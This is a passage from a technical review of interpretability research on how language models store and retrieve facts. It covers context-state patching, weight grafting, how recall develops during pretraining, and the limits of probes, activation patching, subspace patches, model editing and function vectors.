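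Liu and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves likely answers at the last position from the wording of the question, while it is still resolving the intermediate steps at the subject's position. They suggest that later attention layers then select among these answers. For example, a question that ends by asking for a capital could lead the model to retrieve "Austin" before it has worked out "Texas". Such early guesses may matter more in weaker models. In GPT-J, disturbing the lower layers had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the subject, but in Llama 3 8B the effect was much smaller at the last few tokens.

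Newer models are much better at these questions, even when they must answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions with chains that are hard to memorise, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance with four steps.

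Part of Gemini's success came from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, the model got 46% of the two-step questions right. Filler adds tokens but no layers, and at each layer a token can use only what earlier tokens have computed in lower layers, so filler cannot allow a longer chain of dependent steps. It may instead give the model more positions at which to retrieve facts in parallel, so that the model retrieves "Texas" at one of them in an early enough layer.

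When Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 completed two- and three-step chains perfectly and got more than 75% of the four-step chains right. The network is therefore deep enough to follow these chains, and the harder part seems to be retrieving each fact from memory early enough for the next step to use it.

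## Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model can memorise a fact and still fail to produce it when asked in a new form. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an early example. Models trained on invented biographies could reproduce them, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on questions about half of the people, they still answered almost no questions about the other half correctly. They did better on those questions when the biographies in the original training were more varied.

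This failure may occur because the model stored the facts poorly or because it didn't learn how to retrieve them from a question. Ordinary training can't distinguish these explanations, because the model learns a fact and the form in which it appears at the same time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated them by teaching the model ways of asking first and new facts afterwards.

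### The same new facts after different training

They worked mainly with Pythia-410M (24 layers) and the capitals of invented countries:

1. One copy of the model learns 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." A second copy learns the same facts as statements and in four other forms, including "Capital of A: B." and "Name the capital of A: B."
2. Both copies then learn 1,000 new facts from identical text, which contains only statements.

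The researchers tested both copies on 300 of the new facts and averaged the results over eight training runs:

| Prompt | Statements only in stage 1 | Five forms in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

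The second stage was the same for both copies, so the difference in the list form (second row) must come from the first stage. The two copies did about equally well on the original statements, so weak learning of the new facts does not explain the difference. The first copy also scored 0.0% on the list form after four times as much training on the statements.

The earlier facts did not have to be true. Accuracy on the list form was 63.9% after a first stage with the wrong capital for every country, and 90.0% after a first stage on currencies. The model therefore transfers a way of responding to a request that is largely independent of the particular facts.

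The ability to retrieve facts transfers more easily to new facts than to new wordings. The list form appears in neither stage, but it differs from the trained form "Capital of A:" only by a dash. The second copy did poorly on "X's capital is" and "X capital:". Jang and colleagues note that these two prompts share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the forms in the first stage.

Word order is another possible reason. In all five trained forms, "capital" comes before the country, so the model could learn to look up the capital at the country's token. The causal mask prevents this when the country comes first. If that is the reason, the model learned the subject and the relation partly as a unit.

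A further test of the statement-only copy was inconclusive. Across 16 prompts, accuracy rose with the number of final words that a prompt shared with the training sentence, from 2% for one word to 42% for two and 97% for four. But the three prompts that shared only one word were also the only ones that put the country before the relation, so word order could explain their low accuracy.

### The context state

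Jang and colleagues looked for the cause in what they call the context state, the hidden state just before the answer. In the list form, this is the state at the colon. They took the copy trained only on statements, gave it a list prompt, and replaced the context state with one from another prompt. The table shows how often the model then gave the right capital, by the layer that received the new state (counting from 0):

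| Prompt that supplied the state | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (same country) | 94.8% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| The capital of X is (another country) | 94.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| The currency of X is | 94.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| The population of X is | 94.8% | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| The weather today is | 94.8% | 73.4% | 1.8% |

Without a patch, accuracy was 0.0%, and patching in a random vector of the same size did not raise it. The reverse patch, from the list form into "The capital of X is", lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

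At layer 0, the patch only replaces the colon with the word "is", because attention has not yet brought anything to that position. Much of the effect at layer 4 also comes from this replacement, since even a sentence about the weather restores 73.4%. By layer 6, the replacement is no longer enough, and the state has to come from a prompt that names a country. But the weather sentence also differs in grammar, so the missing country may not be the only reason it fails at layer 6.

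Patching the country's token instead of the last position had no effect at any layer. This result does not show whether the two forms produce the same subject representation, because the appendix lists only states from the ends of prompts as donors. Inserting such a state at the country's token would overwrite the country's name.

A single direction accounts for much of the context state's effect. The researchers obtained it by subtracting the state at the end of "The value of X:" from the state at the end of "The value of X is", which leaves mainly the difference between the two endings. Adding this "value" direction at layer 4 raised accuracy on the list form from 0.0% to 92.1%. Adding the average difference between the statement and list states to a list prompt also restores retrieval, but accuracy was only 1.0% when the researchers removed the "value" direction from that difference.

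### The form of a request is not its relation

The context state and the task representation in a factual prompt can be at the same position, but these experiments detect different information there. When Wang and colleagues transplanted a relation in Mistral, the answer changed to fit the donor's relation. Here, a state from a prompt about currency helps the model give a capital. The patch must therefore supply something that requests for a capital and a currency share, such as the form of a statement that the answer will complete.

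The depths also differ. Wang and colleagues' transplants rarely worked before the ninth of 32 layers, whereas layer 4 of 24 is a sixth of the way up. Attention layers after layer 4 can still read "Capital" from the list prompt, so the model keeps the receiver's relation.

The test of transfer from currencies has a weakness, because this copy of the model had learned only capitals for the invented countries and could not have recalled a currency even if the patched state specified that task. Jang and colleagues also trained a model on five relations at once, and the gap between forms appeared for all five. Patching a currency state into that model's list prompt for a capital would be a stricter test.

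The form of a request thus seems to be a third kind of information, alongside the relation and the subject. Consistent with this, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation differ greatly between prompt formats.

### Changing the state while the model learns

The patches show that the context state matters at the time of retrieval. To test whether it also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues changed it only in the second stage. The training sentences remained ordinary statements. For each sentence, the researchers chose at random to move the layer 4 state before the answer towards its average in the list, "Capital of X:" or question form, or to leave it unchanged. They calculated these shifts from other facts and removed them after training.

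The shift raised accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. The test used this prompt because the list form had helped to define the shifts. Accuracy on the original statement form stayed at 99.5%. The shift also worked in Pythia-1.4B (26.6% to 90.4%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (48.2% to 99.3%), although random shifts in Qwen reached 72.2%.

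A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that a layer multiplies the state s by a matrix W, and that one training step adds a · sᵀ to W, where a points towards the right answer. When the layer later receives a different state s′, the step has changed its output by

change in output = a · (s · s′)

If s is (1, 0) and s′ is (0, 1), then s · s′ is 0 and the training has no effect on the new prompt. Shifting s to (1, 1) during training makes the product 1, so the training also helps with the new prompt. Earlier training on several forms could help for a similar reason, since Jang and colleagues found that such training made the context states of the list and statement forms more alike in later layers.

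These results come from models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters that learned invented facts from repeated template sentences. How much a model needs the first stage also depends on what it has already learned. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list prompts without that stage, compared with 4.0% for Pythia-1.4B. Larger models may have learned most of the common forms of request well before fine-tuning.

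Language models can still fail to retrieve facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the tested facts but cannot directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reason before answering, this share falls to 11% or 12%. These failures depend on how well known the fact is and on the direction of the question, so the context state is not necessarily their cause.

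### Which weights learn the fact

If facts and ways of retrieving them are separate, learning each may change different weights. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by replacing some of a model's weights with those of a fine-tuned copy at chosen tokens and layers as the model ran. The fine-tuning text described invented films, including which actors had starred together.

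Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last position recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance on the new facts, while using them everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none. In some cases one of the two positions was enough. The two positions correspond to those where Geva and colleagues found subject enrichment and attribute extraction.

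To separate the fact from the task, Nief and colleagues trained one copy of each model on similar sentences that did not teach the tested facts, and another on the tested facts. At the last position, the weights that determine the attention pattern could come from the first copy, but the MLPs and the matrices that write the attention heads' output to the residual stream had to come from the second. This combination worked well in Gemma and Llama 3 but much less well in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. So in the newer models, attention patterns learned from other facts can be used to retrieve a new one.

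Retrieval can involve a further step, as when a model learns where someone lives and then has to name the local language. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) suggest that models learn such steps when they are trained on the consequences of facts they already know. They taught OLMo-7B (32 layers) an invented rule that linked a person's city to an animal. The model applied the rule to new people much better when it had been trained on the original group's cities before their animals, or on a mix of the two, than when it had been trained on the animals first.

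The researchers then took the weight change from learning the animals and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animal that followed from each person's new city improved from 9.13 to 1.13, where 0 is best. The weight change must therefore contain something like the rule, although it also carried over some of the original answers.

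A model that can recall a fact may still be unable to use it in other ways. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer to a known relation an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for places in Europe and "zebra" for places in Asia. After learning that Paris goes with "crab", a model should choose "crab" for Munich too. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject representation before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models). The correlation remained at 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for factors including the model's ability to recall the original facts. The form of the subject representation may therefore affect what a model can learn next, though a correlation cannot prove that it does.

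### How recall develops during pretraining

During pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text, models seem to develop some of the machinery for retrieval before they learn the facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed an 8-layer model as it learned invented biographies. The model first learned which attributes were common overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals.

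During this plateau, the model increasingly attended to a person's name when it had to predict an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. They think that without these patterns, the training signal from a wrong answer does not reach the name's tokens effectively, so the MLPs cannot easily store facts there.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, found a similar order when they continued pretraining small models on invented facts. Extraction developed first, in the middle and upper layers, and subject enrichment developed later, in the lower layers. Instruction tuning may leave much of this mechanism in place, since *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuning mostly changed how strongly existing heads contribute when a prompt contradicts a stored fact.

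*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMo-7B, a larger model trained on ordinary text, at 40 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) and in its final form. Using 160 facts from ten relations, the study traced which attention heads and MLPs contributed to each predicted token. A component could contribute throughout the sentence (a general role), mainly to the subject and answer, to the answers of one relation, or to the answer of a single fact.

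| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | Start of the period studied | End |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Answers of one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer of a single fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

General heads dominated at first, and more specialised ones appeared later. General heads kept their role from one checkpoint to the next 95% of the time, compared with 48% for heads specific to one fact, which often became inactive or began to serve a whole relation. This turnover makes it unlikely that a fact depends permanently on one head.

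The MLPs changed less than the heads. Most had a general role early on, and many switched to contributing to the answers for particular relations around when accuracy passed 80%. But each MLP has thousands of neurons, so individual neurons may have changed roles without affecting the classification of the whole MLP. The researchers also used a different threshold for MLPs than for heads.

The model learned relations whose answers are places or similar categories before relations whose answers are people's names. Accuracy on the first group, which included capitals and official languages, reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens. The second group, which covered authors, chief executives and film directors, reached 80% after about 293 billion. Official languages were the first relation to reach 100%.

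Hakimi and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the relations, because there are many more prominent people than places to choose from. Frequency is at least as plausible an explanation, since the subjects and answers in the first group appeared about 92,000 times each on average in the text they searched, compared with about 2,000 in the second. The order therefore does not show that some relations are inherently easier to learn. The roles describe which outputs a component contributes to, so they cannot show whether the model learned to represent a relation before it learned about the subjects.

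## What probes and interventions can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence for separate task and subject representations comes from probes and interventions. Both can give misleading results, and several studies have tested when this happens.

### Readable but not used

A probe may read a relation or a fact from a hidden state even if later layers never use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, looked for such a case in small transformers (10 layers) that they trained on a task with a known formula. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at that position in the base-B form of N. In base 7, for example, 100 becomes 202, so the digit at position 1 (counting from 0 on the right) is 0. The formula is

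digit = floor(N / B^D) mod B

Here "floor" rounds down and "mod B" gives the remainder after division by B. In the example, 100 / 7 is about 14.3, which rounds down to 14, and dividing 14 by 7 leaves a remainder of 0.

Across three training runs, the models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base. Linear probes could decode every step of the formula from their hidden states. At the token for D, a probe predicted B^D at layer 0 with an R² of 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For N / B^D, the R² was 0.96 at layer 2. For the final digit, the R² was highest at layer 9, where it reached 0.94 at one of the positions that produce the answer. These results are consistent with the models dividing N by B^D at the token for D and sending the result to the output, but they don't establish that the models do this.

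Darade and Thorat tested this by changing only what the output positions read from D's token. They replaced it with what those positions would have read in a donor prompt that differed in one of the three numbers:

| Number that differs in the donor | Receiver's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

At this token, only a different D changed the answer, and mostly in the early layers. If the output had used N / B^D from this token, a different N or B should have changed the answer too. Blocking the output's attention to D's token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73%. A search for the most important attention routes suggested that N, B and D reach the output mostly separately and combine there.

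Probes could also read some of the formula's intermediate values fairly easily from the same networks before training, when their weights were still random. A high probe score can therefore come partly from the way a transformer mixes its inputs, whether or not it has learned to use the result.

Darade and Thorat defend probes by pointing out that their own supplied the hypothesis that the interventions then tested. They didn't work out what happens at the output positions, where the model might still compute something like the formula. A small model trained on one task also cannot show how often large language models contain readable but unused information. Still, the result means that reading a relation from a hidden state, as Popovič and Färber did, is weaker evidence than transplanting it and seeing the answer change.

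### The clearest layer may not be the one that matters

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct (both 32 layers) represent numbers from 1 to 1,000. Distances between the hidden states depended mainly on the ratio of two numbers, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. This pattern was present in many layers and clearest in the later ones, and the study examined which layers use it.

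Cacioli then asked the models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", and shifted their hidden states along a direction that tracked size. The table compares the effect with that of random directions:

| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest pattern) | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times |
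| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest pattern) | 2.29 times |

In Llama, the layer with the clearest pattern had almost no specific effect. In Mistral, the difference was small. Even at Llama's layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points. The paper gives two different sizes for the effect at layer 23 (0.001 and 0.011).

The negative result at layer 23 is also weaker evidence than the positive one at layer 5. Cacioli estimated the direction from 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit the data perfectly, and the model may use a different one. The comparison may also have already happened by layer 23. Agarwal's patches at a country's token worked almost every time in earlier layers but failed in late ones. A late layer can thus represent a subject clearly even when that representation no longer affects the answer.

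This is another reason not to assume that a model retrieves a fact at the layer where the fact is easiest to read. Hochman and colleagues' tests on subjects had already suggested that retrieval happens at a different layer.

### Noise or another name

Activation patching repairs a corrupted run, and the result depends on the kind of corruption. Causal tracing, which pointed to the MLPs around layer 15 of GPT-2 XL (48 layers), adds noise to the subject. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts to compare this with substituting a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The effect of restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a substituted subject. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

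One possible reason is that noise creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, which can disrupt more than the fact it removes. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small (12 layers), using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads copy the correct name, "Mary", and normally give it an attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads switched to "John" and otherwise worked as usual. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

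Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak look sharper. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, the highest joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The gap between tokens also depends on the measure. With replaced subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

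The peak under noise may still be real, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim otherwise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. The two methods may measure different things. Noise removes almost everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, whereas replacing it with the Colosseum keeps that information because the Colosseum is also a landmark. An MLP that supplies what the two have in common would therefore have an effect under noise but not under replacement.

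Swapping tasks or subjects between prompts needs no noise, since both runs use ordinary text. Wang and colleagues tested Mistral both by repairing noisy prompts and by making transplants between normal ones. The two methods gave the same order in which the relation and the subject take effect, but not the same exact layers, so the order seems more reliable than the layer numbers.

### A patch can open a new pathway

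To isolate one piece of information, researchers often replace only the part of a state that lies along a chosen direction. If a is the receiver's state, b is the donor's and v is a direction of length one, then

patched state = a + ((b − a) · v) v

The term (b − a) · v measures how far apart the two states are along v. The patch removes this difference and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

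Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 · (first unit) + 2 · (second unit) + 1 · (third unit)

The output normally comes from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

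Suppose that x is 1 in the receiver and 5 in the donor, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, matching the donor's output. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0) / √2 also gives an output of 5. The states differ by 4 / √2 in this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the receiver's state and gives (3, 2, 1). The third unit still has the receiver's value, but the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5 because the difference in the first unit led the patch to activate the second.

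Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report that it also occurs in GPT-2. To detect it, they split the direction into a part that affects the output of the next weight matrix and a part that does not, then patched only the first part. For the directions they distrust, the effect disappeared.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the extra pathway as a fact about the network's geometry and argue that the test would also reject good directions. In the example, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the readable part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

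That calculation uses a vector shorter than length one, which the patching formula does not allow. Rescaling the vector to length one makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues state. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The bad direction has the same readable part, so it also passes the test. The example shows how a misleading patch can arise, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect one.

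Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the evidence from real models. In the GPT-2 experiment, the suspect directions in the MLPs switched the model's answer from one name to the other in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. The effect looked larger when measured by how much the logit difference between the names shrank. But that difference can halve without changing the answer, as it does when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

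Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer. They recommend learning a direction from many facts and testing it on others. Thavarasa and Sukumar's directions for choosing between "dog" and "cat" failed a test like this, with almost no effect on "fox" and "owl".

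Whole-state transplants, such as those that make a model answer "Tokyo", are less exposed to this problem because the researcher does not search for a direction and the model itself produced the donor's state. Combining that state with the receiver's other tokens is still artificial, so it matters that Variengien and Winsor found much of the normal mechanism still operating after their patches.

### Finding a fact and changing it

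If causal tracing shows which layer holds a fact, that should also be a good layer in which to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers) could recall. They measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each layer and then edited that layer to make the model give a false answer. They used ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that changes one weight matrix in one MLP. Their measure of success was

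rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises P from 0.20 to 0.92, the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

A large tracing effect did not predict a successful edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

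These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer. Its average score was above 0.96 at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably comes from failed edits there, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain. Yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even when the goal was to restore the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost exactly what causal tracing measures.

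The result suggests that a successful edit does not prove the edited layer had stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. This would fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have an alternative path through higher layers.

Causal tracing may still be right about where hidden states contain information. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than another. The separation of task and subject depends on which tokens hold the information and when it reaches the last position. Editing experiments do not test either of these directly.

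### Vectors that work in some models and not in others

Most of the early work on task vectors and function vectors used a small number of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested both methods much more widely, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with five real examples. The table shows how many combinations reached a given share of the accuracy with examples:

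| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are on the high side because the researchers used the best layer for every combination and, for the tuned function vectors, also the best strength and number of attention heads. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples gave.

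The failures followed few clear patterns. Function vectors often worked poorly for translation from English into another language. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences.

Some models also seem to spread a task over many more heads than others. In Mistral-7B v0.3 (32 layers), function vectors for capitals had little effect until they included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and they kept improving up to 512. Todd and colleagues needed only 10 heads in GPT-J.

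A vector can fail because the model has no compact representation of the task or because the method did not capture it. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained vectors that worked much better than extracted ones, which suggests that the method may sometimes be the cause.

The swap between complete prompts has worked more often. It succeeded in nearly all of Variengien and Winsor's tests, although they counted only tasks that a model already did well, and their models date from 2023 or earlier. A model can therefore carry out a transplanted request even if researchers cannot compress the task into a vector that works without its examples. But Da Silva and colleagues found uneven results, which is a good reason to test each new model instead of assuming that results from GPT-J or Llama will apply to it.

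The same study found that a logit-lens pattern also varied between models. DoLa is a method meant to make answers more factual by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer, on the assumption that facts emerge gradually. On a test of truthfulness, it clearly helped the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B but gave little or no benefit in the other eight models. In several of the models, true and false answers both had low probabilities until a particular layer, where both began to rise. In such models, an early reading is a poor predictor of which answer will end up more probable.

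### Other ways to divide the layers

Two studies from 2025 divide the network by depth in ways that seem to compete with the division between task and subject. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) assigns recall mainly to the early and middle layers and reasoning to deeper ones. The abstract mentions three model families, but the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) on 60 questions. Half were recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the rest required reasoning, such as working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

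One study compared a model's internal activity on recall and reasoning questions, using measures such as the size of the MLP outputs and how widely the attention heads spread their attention. It describes layers 0 to 6 as mostly for recall and layers 17 to 27 as mostly for reasoning. Its own consistency check does not support this well, because the layers that reliably favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that reliably favoured recall included 17, 19 and 25.

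The interventions are better evidence that the two abilities use partly different components. Switching off the components linked to recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning, while switching off those linked to reasoning lowered it by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15% is four or five questions.

Fartale and colleagues compared two kinds of question, whereas the relation and the subject are parts of the same question. Even a clean split between the two kinds would therefore be consistent with the separation of task and subject. For example, "What is the capital of France?" counts entirely as recall, but the model still has to apply "capital of" to France.

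In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed, mainly using Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half often had a large effect, including at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half at earlier tokens barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, but it did affect the prediction at the token where the layer was skipped. Near the middle of the network, the logit lens's predictions also began to match the model's final ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

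This can be reconciled with attribute extraction, because skipping a late layer at "France" removes only what that layer adds, and heads at the last position can still read the facts that earlier layers put there. Raising "Paris" above "Tokyo" and "euro" would also count as refining the next token's probabilities. Transplanting a request in Llama 2 70B worked best at about the depth where the refinement begins in Llama 3.1 70B, and both models have 80 layers.

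Results differ somewhat on when the last position stops depending on earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's state in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. The result for a two-step question was similar but less clear. In Agarwal's experiments with Llama-3-8B, the country's token controlled the answer until layers 20 to 22. These results don't settle the disagreement, because the prompts differed and the replacement results come from individual examples.

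Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use the later layers more for questions with more steps. This fits poorly with the idea, suggested by Biran and colleagues' results, that each extra step needs a later lookup. It fits better with Liu and colleagues' finding that in longer chains the model can retrieve likely answers before it finishes the intermediate steps. But the measure Csordás and colleagues used averages the influence of whole layers over the answer, so it could miss one fact appearing a few layers later than another.

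Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers. This supports comparing models within a family by relative depth instead of layer number. Relative depth works less well for comparing models across families, since the best relative depth for Agarwal's relation swap varied widely between them.
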